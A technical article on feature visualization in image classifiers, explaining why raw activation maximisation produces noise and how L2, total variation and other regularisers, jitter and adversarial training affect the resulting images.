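# Regularisers for feature visualization: why raw activation maximisation gives noise, and what jitter, frequency penalties and image priors change

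## What feature visualization does and where a regulariser acts

In feature visualization, a researcher chooses part of a neural network and optimises an image, starting from random noise, until that part responds strongly. The resulting image is evidence about what that part detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to experiments in the 1950s, in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Artificial networks are easier to study this way because the researcher can calculate how every pixel affects every response.

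Without constraints, the procedure usually fills the image with fine noise that means nothing to a person, even though the network responds to it strongly. Practitioners therefore add a regulariser, which is anything that makes the search favour some images over others. Much of the technical literature is about which regulariser to use. Disputes about the method are often over whether a more readable image also represents the network more accurately.

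### Networks, units and objectives

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (for red, green and blue), and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These steps are differentiable, which means that a tiny change to one pixel changes each activation at a definite rate. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes an activation's rates for all the pixels in one backward pass. Together these rates form the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the activation fastest.

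The thing the researcher wants to visualize is the unit, and the number that measures its response is the objective. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, each activation has a position and a channel, the channel being the filter that produced it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list five common objectives:

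- a neuron, meaning one channel at one position;
- a channel, meaning the same filter at all positions together;
- a whole layer, through the squares of all its activations (the objective behind the "DeepDream" pictures);
- a class logit;
- a class probability, read off after softmax.

They made most of their own images with the channel objective.

Maximising a class's logit gives a different image from maximising its softmax probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 1, softmax gives the first a probability of e²/(e² + 2e), about 58%. Lowering the other two logits to −3 raises that probability to about 99% without changing the first logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit for this reason, and they got worse images when they tried the probability.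 Olah and colleagues also got worse images with the probability but are less sure why. They suggest that softmax may just be hard to optimise through, although a standard workaround for that difficulty made no difference in their trials. Maximising the probability may better show what is peculiar to the target class. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that raises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the logit for "impala", since the two antelopes look alike.

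A unit can also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mix of a layer's neurons. Olah and colleagues show a neuron in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and they take such mixed responses as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the real images that most activated random directions and found them as coherent as the images for single neurons; Olah and colleagues find random directions interpretable less often. More recent work chooses directions deliberately. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimises images so that a layer's activations line up with a direction that represents a human concept. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies image-generating diffusion models, compares raw channels with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features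 from the same layer. An SAE feature is a direction that a second network finds while learning to rebuild the activations from few active parts.

### Gradient ascent on the image

Whatever the unit, the basic search is the same:

1. Fill an image $x_0$ with random values.
2. Run the network on the current image $x_t$ and read off the objective $L(x_t)$.
3. Run backpropagation to get the gradient of $L$ with respect to the pixels, leaving the network's weights alone.
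4. Add a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the gradient to the image: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\partial L/\partial x_t$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective reaches a threshold, stops rising, or the allotted steps run out.

Training a network uses nearly the same loop, but adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They used convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches.

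*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced this search and named it activation maximisation. The paper's method keeps the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) fixed by rescaling the image after every step. Without a constraint, the search would never end for a unit whose activation is just a weighted sum of pixels, because doubling every pixel value doubles the activation. With the norm fixed, the best input for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of the unit's weights.

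Deeper units have no such formula, and gradient ascent is guaranteed to find only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit. For 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 photographic patches, most starts led to roughly the same picture. This was no longer true for 20 × 20 patches, and they doubted that larger images would yield one simple picture per unit.

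### Adversarial examples

The noise that an unrestrained search produces is closely related to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small, carefully computed change that makes a network give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, although a classifier labels the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network classify $x + r$ as $l$. In one set of photographs, they got the classifier AlexNet to label every altered image "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

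Feature visualization normally starts from noise, so there is no original photograph to preserve. The result is therefore closer to the "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which people cannot recognise but classifiers assign to a familiar class with 99.99% confidence. Both cases involve an adversarial pattern, which strongly changes a network's activations but means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues suspect that these patterns arise partly from the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network.

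### The objective with a regulariser

Most regularised methods fit one formula, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; L(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

$L$ is the objective, $R$ is a number that grows as the image becomes less acceptable, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily $R$ counts against $L$ in the score $L - \lambda R$. Take two made-up candidates, a noisy image with $L = 50$ and $R = 400$ and a smoother one with $L = 30$ and $R = 100$. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the noisy image scores higher, with 30 against 25. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the smoother one scores higher, with 20 against 10. The network is the same in both cases, so the winning image depends on the choice of $\lambda$ as well as on the network.

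Simonyan and colleagues used $R(x) = \|x\|^2$, the sum of squared pixel values, on a classifier with 1,000 classes. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) aims to reconstruct an image from the activations it caused, so it minimises the mismatch in activations plus $\lambda R(x)$. It describes $R$ as a natural image prior, an assumption about what plausible images look like. Nguyen and colleagues' survey defines the prior in terms of probability. If $L$ is the log-probability of the unit's class given the image, and $-\lambda R$ is (up to a constant) the log-probability of the image itself, then the formula picks the most probable image for that class. No one can write down the true probability of a photograph, so every $R$ in use is an approximation. The sum of squares is a crude one because it ignores how the pixels are arranged.

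### Spatial frequency

Most regularisers act on the arrangement of pixels, which is usually described by spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness or colour changes across the image. A clear sky fading towards the horizon is low frequency, while static on an old television is high frequency.

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 5, 7, 5, 7 equals a constant 6 plus an alternating wave of −1, +1, −1, +1. A full image combines many waves of different frequencies and orientations, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). In an image 256 pixels wide, the slowest horizontal wave completes one cycle across the width and the fastest completes 128, changing sign at every pixel. The inverse transform recovers the original pixels exactly.

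Natural images hold most of their energy in the low frequencies, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike. Strong pixel-level noise therefore makes an image measurably different from a photograph. But the sharp edges in photographs need high frequencies, so suppressing high frequencies will blur edges as well as remove noise.

### Four places for a restraint

A regulariser can act on the image itself. The penalty $R(x)$ can discourage extreme pixel values, or large differences between neighbouring pixels, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's total variation penalty. The image can also be cleaned directly at every step, for instance with a slight blur, which allows operations that have no usable derivative. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) combined several such measures, and *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (Tyka, 2016)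 used a filter that smooths away noise but preserves edges.

A regulariser can also act between the image and the network. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so the search in effect maximises the average of $L(\tau(x))$ over many transformations $\tau$. A pattern that scores well only at one exact alignment has a low average. Olah and colleagues credit *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) with introducing jitter, a random shift by a few pixels.

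A regulariser can also change how the search moves. The search can adjust the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels, or it can keep the pixels and alter the gradient. The project that includes Øygard's *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe* blurred the gradient, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* divides each of the gradient's wave components by its frequency. A reversible change of this sort, called preconditioning, makes some images quicker to reach than others but excludes none. Limiting resolution is stricter, because fine detail is unavailable for a while. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) limited resolution when maximising the response that a model of brain activity predicted for the brain's face area. When the search began at 64 × 64 pixels and moved up to 128 and 256, the predicted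 response of the face area was 13.33 times the average of the other regions, compared with 3.59 times when it began at full resolution.

Finally, a regulariser can use information from real images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched among the outputs of a generator, a second network that had learned to produce realistic pictures. Fel and colleagues use much less of this information. They fix the magnitude of every wave at its average over a set of photographs and search only over the phases, so their method also changes the parameterisation. Researchers often combine regularisers. For example, *SALVE* (2025) visualizes SAE features using random transformations and penalties on pixel values and total variation.

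### From no regularisation to real photographs

Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum according to how strongly they restrict the result. Unregularised optimisation is the least restrictive, followed by frequency penalties, transformation robustness and learned priors such as generators. At the most restrictive end, the researcher searches a dataset for the real images that activate the unit most, instead of synthesising one.

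Those dataset examples are realistic by construction and show variety, but Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation is still useful because it can separate what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause. Nguyen and colleagues' survey gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. We can't tell from the photograph whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. An optimised image starts with neither, and if branches don't increase the activation, the gradient doesn't push the image towards including one.

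I find no flaw in that as far as it goes, but it holds best for weak regularisers.

A generator trained on photographs of perched birds may add a branch on its own, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that with learned priors it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the network and which from the prior. Without a regulariser, the noise does help cause the activation, but practitioners remove it because people cannot interpret it and it does not appear in ordinary photographs.

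Optimisation also tends to return a single extreme example. One of Olah and colleagues' images, with eyes and downward curves, suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several deliberately different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. Dataset examples broadly supported this, including a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

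### The methods up to 2017

The main steps came within eight years. Each date is when the work was first published or posted, except Øygard's, which is the year Olah and colleagues give for his work.

| Year | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Erhan and colleagues | Activation maximisation with a fixed image norm |
| 2013 | Simonyan and colleagues | Squared-pixel penalty; logits of an ImageNet classifier |
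| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Adversarial examples; units shown through real images |
| 2014 | Mahendran and Vedaldi | Total variation, for reconstructing images |
| 2014 | Nguyen and colleagues | Fooling images |
| 2015 | Yosinski and colleagues | Several regularisers combined |
| 2015 | Mordvintsev and colleagues | Jitter and optimisation at several scales |
| 2015 | Øygard | Blurring of the gradient |
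| 2016 | Tyka | Edge-preserving bilateral filter |
| 2016 | Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Generator network as a learned prior |
| 2017 | Olah and colleagues | Fourier parameterisation combined with random transformations |

Credit for blurring the image is unclear. Olah and colleagues credit the fooling-images paper, the 2019 survey uses the work of Yosinski and colleagues as its example, and Tyka, in a post, thanks Øygard and Kyle McDonald as among the first to use filters this way.

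## Why optimising pixels directly produces noise

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimised an image for a GoogLeNet neuron without a regulariser, and the result was noisy even with a carefully tuned step size. A long run usually also brings out some of what the neuron detects in photographs, but fine, noisy patterns still dominate the image.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran a similar search on ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier. Starting from photographs or noise, they took 200 steps to maximise single neurons in the layer just before the logits. They let the image move a distance of up to 1,000 from its starting point, which is no limit in practice. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if each lies between 0 and 1, no two images are more than √150,528 ≈ 388 apart. The activations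 rose easily, but many of the results still looked like the starting image, and the rest mostly contained abstract patterns.

The optimiser is working correctly, so the question is why images like these score so highly. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they did not fully understand why. They suspected the layers that shrink the image, and later work has tested that idea and proposed other explanations.

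### Uneven gradients from striding and pooling

A strided convolution is one way to shrink an image. It slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across its input and computes one output at each position. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height.

In the backward pass, each output sends gradient to every pixel in its window, so a pixel that lies in two windows collects two contributions. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, point out that the windows overlap unevenly whenever the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride. Take one row of pixels, a kernel of size 3 and a stride of 2:

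$$y_j = w_0x_{2j} + w_1x_{2j+1} + w_2x_{2j+2}.$$

Pixel $x_2$ lies in the windows of both $y_0$ and $y_1$, while $x_1$ and $x_3$ lie in one window each. If every weight is 1 and every output has a gradient of 1, the interior pixels receive gradients of 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. With a kernel of size 4, each interior pixel lies in exactly two windows, so they all receive a gradient of 2.

On a two-dimensional image, the counts for rows and columns multiply. With kernel 3 and stride 2, a quarter of the pixels receive 4 contributions, half receive 2, and a quarter receive 1. This checkerboard repeats every two pixels, which is the highest frequency an image can hold. It stays in the same place at every step, so after 100 identical steps, a pixel with 4 contributions has changed four times as much as a pixel with 1.

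The learned weights can cancel this pattern or recreate it. With kernel 3 and weights 1, 2, 1, pixels covered by two windows receive 1 + 1 and the others receive 2, so the gradient is even. With kernel 4 and weights 1, 0, 1, 0, the overlap is even, but the pixels alternately receive 2 and 0. Odena and colleagues found that image-generating networks, which use the same operation in their forward pass, rarely balance the weights completely, because doing so rules out many useful kernels. Networks whose windows overlapped evenly still often learned kernels that left a milder checkerboard.

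Convolutions can leave a repeating pattern in the gradient even when their windows don't overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, moved with a stride of 2. When the objective is the sum of the outputs, three of every four pixels receive a gradient of +1 and the fourth receives −1. A 1 × 1 kernel with stride 2 is more extreme, because it skips three of every four input positions and sends them no gradient. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such layers, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) links them to noise in images that gradient descent reconstructs from activations.

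Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so in the backward pass that position receives the whole gradient and the others receive nothing. For a 2 × 2 window with an incoming gradient of 1, max pooling returns 1 to one position and 0 to the other three, whereas average pooling would return ¼ to each. Odena and colleagues saw a less orderly high-frequency pattern alongside the checkerboard and attributed it to max pooling. The position of the largest value depends on the image, which would explain why this pattern is less orderly.

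Odena and colleagues have some evidence that the unevenness in the gradient reaches the image. Part of it comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images by following the gradient of a second network that scores them. When the second network began with a stride-2 convolution, the generated images had strong artefacts that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution instead, the artefacts were very mild. They also found that DeepDream produced much worse artefacts when the network stayed at a fixed position than when its position changed at each step.

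*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed measurements. It tracks the share of high frequencies in the gradient as it passes back through a ResNet-50, and shows that this share jumps at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights showed a similar profile, so training can't be the cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the high frequencies considerably, but some remained, perhaps because of striding. In VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, moving the pooling window one pixel at a time (a stride of 1) also reduced them. A stride of 4 was not noticeably worse than a stride of 2.

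These gradients were each computed once, on a photograph, to find which pixels matter for a classification. A visualization run follows the gradient for hundreds of steps and ends with an image far from any photograph. The measurements therefore identify a source of high frequencies in each step, but they don't show how much of the final noise comes from it.

Noise in vision transformers is harder to explain this way. These models typically cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiply each patch by the same table of weights, which amounts to a convolution with kernel 16 and stride 16. Every pixel lies in exactly one window, so uneven overlap can't occur. But the gradient inside a patch is a mixture of the patterns in the weight table, and these may be fine-grained, as in the 2 × 2 example. Neighbouring patches receive different mixtures, so the gradient can also jump at patch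 borders.

Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from the gradient improved explanations less for a transformer than for convolutional networks, which fits the transformer's lack of pooling. They suggest that a different mechanism may be involved in transformers. Transformer visualizations still have a measured excess of high frequencies, so uneven overlap can't be the general explanation for the noise.

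### Many tiny changes add up

The arithmetic of high-dimensional inputs applies to any architecture. Consider a linear unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, and suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now change each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The activation rises by

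$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

No single value contributes more than 0.00004, and a person would not notice the change. Getting the same rise from a visible patch would mean pushing about 590 values from one extreme to the other, roughly a 14 × 14 pixel square in all three colours.

The effect depends on the direction of each change. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the activation would typically move by about 0.015, which is 388 times less. Brightening the whole image evenly would also do little if the unit has about as many negative weights as positive ones. The most effective change matches the sign of every weight, so it looks like static when neighbouring weights have unrelated signs.

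A deep network behaves almost linearly over a small enough step, with the gradient acting as the weights. Gradient ascent adds up hundreds of these steps, so an image can produce a very high activation before any recognisable object has formed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe the same effect inside the network. Superposition is the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them directions in activation space that are not quite perpendicular. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If a target feature overlaps with features $1$ to $m$ by small amounts $\epsilon_i$, and the input activates each of them by $\delta_i$, the target gains

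$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i\epsilon_i.$$

If 1,000 features each have an overlap of 0.05 and an activation of 0.1, each contributes 0.005 and together they contribute 5. Ordinary images activate few features at once, and the network can learn negative offsets that suppress these small contributions. An optimised image can activate so many features together that their total contribution exceeds the offsets, and the errors can then grow from layer to layer.

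How vulnerable a unit is still depends on its weights. A unit with 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and the rest zero has a similar weight norm to the one above (3.2 against 3.9), but the same change of 1/255 per value raises its activation by only 0.4. The large number of inputs makes noise an efficient way to raise an activation in some networks, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces such networks.

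### Patterns that predict labels but are invisible to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that training images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label, and that a classifier learns them because its training rewards only correct predictions. A faint texture that no person would notice is as legitimate a piece of evidence as a dog's ears if it predicts "dog" equally well.

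They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set, such as all changes below a certain size:

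$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose a feature that measures ears has an average agreement of 0.6, and a small change to the image can lower it by 0.1. The feature is robust because its agreement is still 0.5 after the change. Now suppose a texture feature has an agreement of 0.3, and a small change can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2. This feature is useful but non-robust, because the change makes it point to the wrong class.

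To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, often one chosen at random, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set consists of almost unchanged pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog marked "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and it classified the unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. Since the visible content of the training pictures could not have taught it this, the small alterations must have carried patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

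They also built a new training set using a network that resists adversarial attacks. For each original training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and optimised it until it produced nearly the same activations in that network as the original. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the new images was accurate and fairly robust. When they used a standard network to build the images instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The results held when the classifier had a different architecture from the network used to build the images.

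Ilyas and colleagues argue that priors imposed to make explanations readable hide features that a standard network relies on. If they are right, the noise in an unregularised visualization contains some of the evidence the network uses on ordinary photographs, and a regularised visualization leaves that evidence out.

Other researchers dispute how widely this applies. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples can be constructed that contain no useful feature and teach a new classifier nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful beyond predicting the labels of one dataset, arguing that truly useful features should also support good general-purpose representations.

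Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small pieces of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a regulariser that brings out the whole nose may be showing roughly what the feature responds to. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) instead describes non-robust features as generally unrecognisable and noise-like when isolated in an image, which is much closer to what an unregularised search returns.

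### The same search on adversarially trained networks

If non-robust features cause much of the noise, then a network without them should give readable images under the same plain search. Adversarial training offers a way to build one. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training images. Adversarial training first looks for the small change that hurts the network most on each image, and then adjusts the weights to cope with it:

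$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\leq\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Engstrom and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 3$ and seven steps of search for each change. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of that size alters each value by about 0.008, or two brightness levels out of 255. They trained ResNet-50 networks both ways on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "fish". They also compared the two kinds of network on full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Their accuracy figures show what the robustness cost:

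| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

On the adversarially trained networks, gradient ascent produced recognisable images with no penalty, random transformation or generator. For a given neuron, it produced the same concept from different starting photographs and from noise, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. On the standard networks, the same procedure gave the poor results described at the start of this section. Adding jitter and random rotations improved the images from a standard VGG16, but they were still much harder to recognise than the robust network's unregularised images.

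In another experiment, they altered a photograph to try to match its activations in the layer before the logits to those of a second, unrelated photograph. In a standard network, they could get very close while the first photograph looked almost the same as before. In the robust network, a close match required a far larger change than those used in its training, and by then the first photograph had come to resemble the second.

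Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, applied the same idea to whole classes. They altered a photograph to push a robust ResNet-50's prediction towards a different class, and the result resembled that class. They also generated new images. Although their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, these images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier recognises the images confidently and they cover many classes. Their images did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better).

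The generated images are weaker evidence than they look. Each began as a random sample from a Gaussian distribution fitted to real photographs of the target class, which already supplied some of the colours and layout, and the optimisation could change it only by a limited amount. Santurkar and colleagues also attribute the high Inception Score partly to their images being, in effect, adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too. The neuron visualizations by Engstrom and colleagues are a cleaner test because they started from plain noise.

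Santurkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, and made it robust to a different kind of small change, one that limits how far any single value may move. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the result was implausible, and the network seemed to have associated "horse" with blue sky. A strong image prior might well have produced a convincing horse and hidden the mistake.

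### Artefact of the search or accurate report

The noise could be a side effect of the optimisation method and the network's architecture, in which case removing it loses nothing of interest, or it could accurately show what the unit responds to. It is accurate in one sense, because the network does respond strongly to the noisy image, and a checkerboard in the gradient means that some pixels affect the activation more than their neighbours. People disagree about whether those responses matter when the network processes a photograph.

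Architecture and input size can't be enough on their own to make noise dominate, which rules out the strongest version of the artefact view. The two ResNet-50s have the same strides, pooling and number of inputs, but the same search gives noise on the standard network and recognisable images on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training may adjust the weights to counteract the unevenness, as the weights 1, 2, 1 do in the small example above. That would reconcile this result with the high frequencies that Muzellec and colleagues found in untrained networks. They measured only standard and untrained networks, so this remains a conjecture.

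But we can't tell from this comparison what the noise in the standard network is made of. Adversarial training changes the whole network and lowers its ImageNet accuracy by 18 percentage points, so a clear image from the robust network is evidence about that network, not the standard one. Engstrom and colleagues argue that their images come entirely from the model, without the bias a regulariser introduces. That is a fair description of the search, but they also describe adversarial training as a prior on what the network learns, so human preference still affects the images through training.

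The mislabelled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues are better evidence on this point. A new classifier trained on them learned a good deal about unaltered photographs, which it could not have done if the patterns it learned from were only accidents of one network's strides or weights. At least some of the patterns that affect a standard network but are invisible to people are therefore real evidence about the class.

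Muzellec and colleagues, however, conclude that the gradient's high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise. They used the gradient to predict how a network's output would change when they altered the image slightly. The predictions were almost as accurate after they removed the high frequencies, and far more accurate than predictions from shuffled or random gradients. Removing the high frequencies also raised the score of the simplest gradient-based explanation from 0.18 to 0.28 on a standard test of whether an explanation picks out the pixels that matter.

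That conclusion is hard to carry over to visualization, because gradient ascent always moves along the gradient itself. If $g_{\text{low}}$ and $g_{\text{high}}$ are the low- and high-frequency parts of the gradient, a small step of size $\eta$ raises the objective by about

$$\eta\left(\|g_{\text{low}}\|^2 + \|g_{\text{high}}\|^2\right).$$

The high frequencies contribute in full proportion to their strength, even if they would hardly matter for most other changes to the image.

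Part of the noise depends on the search method. In *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual gradient is the steepest direction only when step size is measured by squared pixel differences, which ignores smoothness. A measure that also counts differences between neighbouring pixels gives a smoother steepest direction for the same objective. Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that a related change of coordinates seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even without other regularisers. They could not tell whether it led to a different final image or just reached the same one sooner, because their searches were still improving when they stopped.

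Superposition suggests an explanation between the two views. If Gorton and Lewis are right, the noise consists of many real features that are mostly unrelated to the target but whose directions overlap with it. The image would then correctly show what raises the activation but be misleading about what the unit represents. They tested the idea in small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, with one marked exception where features had paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that this happens because every feature an attack can flip adds to the training loss, so adversarial training tends to drop such features, which leaves fewer to share the same space.

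The evidence from a full-sized network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks and found that the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. They could not alter superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether robustness changed. They also write that researchers do not agree on the basic cause of adversarial examples, so the question that Olah and colleagues left open in 2017 has only a partial answer.

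A more direct experiment would be to generate unregularised visualizations for every class, train a new classifier on them alone, and test it on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they trained on photographs they had changed only slightly. A visualization that starts from noise can change much more and may pick up patterns that never occur in photographs. If the new classifier did well, the noise would have to contain features that predict real classes. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the cause might just be that the training images were so unlike photographs.

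## Penalising high frequencies in the image

Whatever the noise consists of, most of it sits at high spatial frequencies, so the most direct remedy is to make those frequencies costly. Some methods subtract a penalty $R$ from the objective, which changes the update in the basic loop to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t}\right).$$

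Others leave the objective alone and smooth the image after each update.

### The L2 penalty

The L2 penalty is the sum of squared pixel values, $R(x) = \|x\|^2$. Its derivative is $2x$, so the update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - 2\epsilon\lambda)\,x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}.$$

Every pixel shrinks by the same fraction at each step. Nguyen and colleagues implemented the penalty this way in their work on fooling images. They subtracted the average ImageNet picture and multiplied what remained by $1-\gamma$ at each step, with $\gamma = 0.01$. A pixel with zero gradient then fades to 37% of its value in 100 steps, so regions that don't affect the unit drift towards the average colour. With this penalty, the mean confidence for their example classes was 98.6%, whereas the unpenalised search quickly passed 99.99%.

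The L2 penalty stops pixel values from growing without limit, but it stays the same when the pixels of a photograph are shuffled. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) accordingly describes L2 alone as insufficient for good images.

Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the square with a sixth power. Doubling a pixel value then multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4, so the penalty barely affects moderate values but strongly suppresses extreme ones. Their follow-up paper, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), added a hard limit on pixel intensity but kept the penalty, because pixels tended to saturate with the limit alone.

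### Total variation

Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For pixel $x_{i,j}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, Mahendran and Vedaldi use

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

and add up the results for the colour channels. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives standard TV, which Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced for image restoration in 1992. Setting $\beta = 2$ gives a sum of squared differences. Mahendran and Vedaldi originally called this TV too, but a footnote in the follow-up corrects the name to "quadratic norm".

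A single row has only horizontal differences, so the penalty is the sum of $|x_{j+1}-x_j|^{\beta}$. The table compares four rows of eight pixels. The L2 column uses each pixel's difference from the average of its row.

| Row | Pixel values | L2 | Absolute differences ($\beta=1$) | Squared differences ($\beta=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth ramp | 0, 1/7, 2/7, …, 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 1/7 |
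| Full-contrast stripes | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Stripes of height 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, … | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The L2 penalty is the same for the edge and the full-contrast stripes. Both difference penalties are seven times as large for the stripes as for the edge, so they suppress strong noise much better than L2 does.

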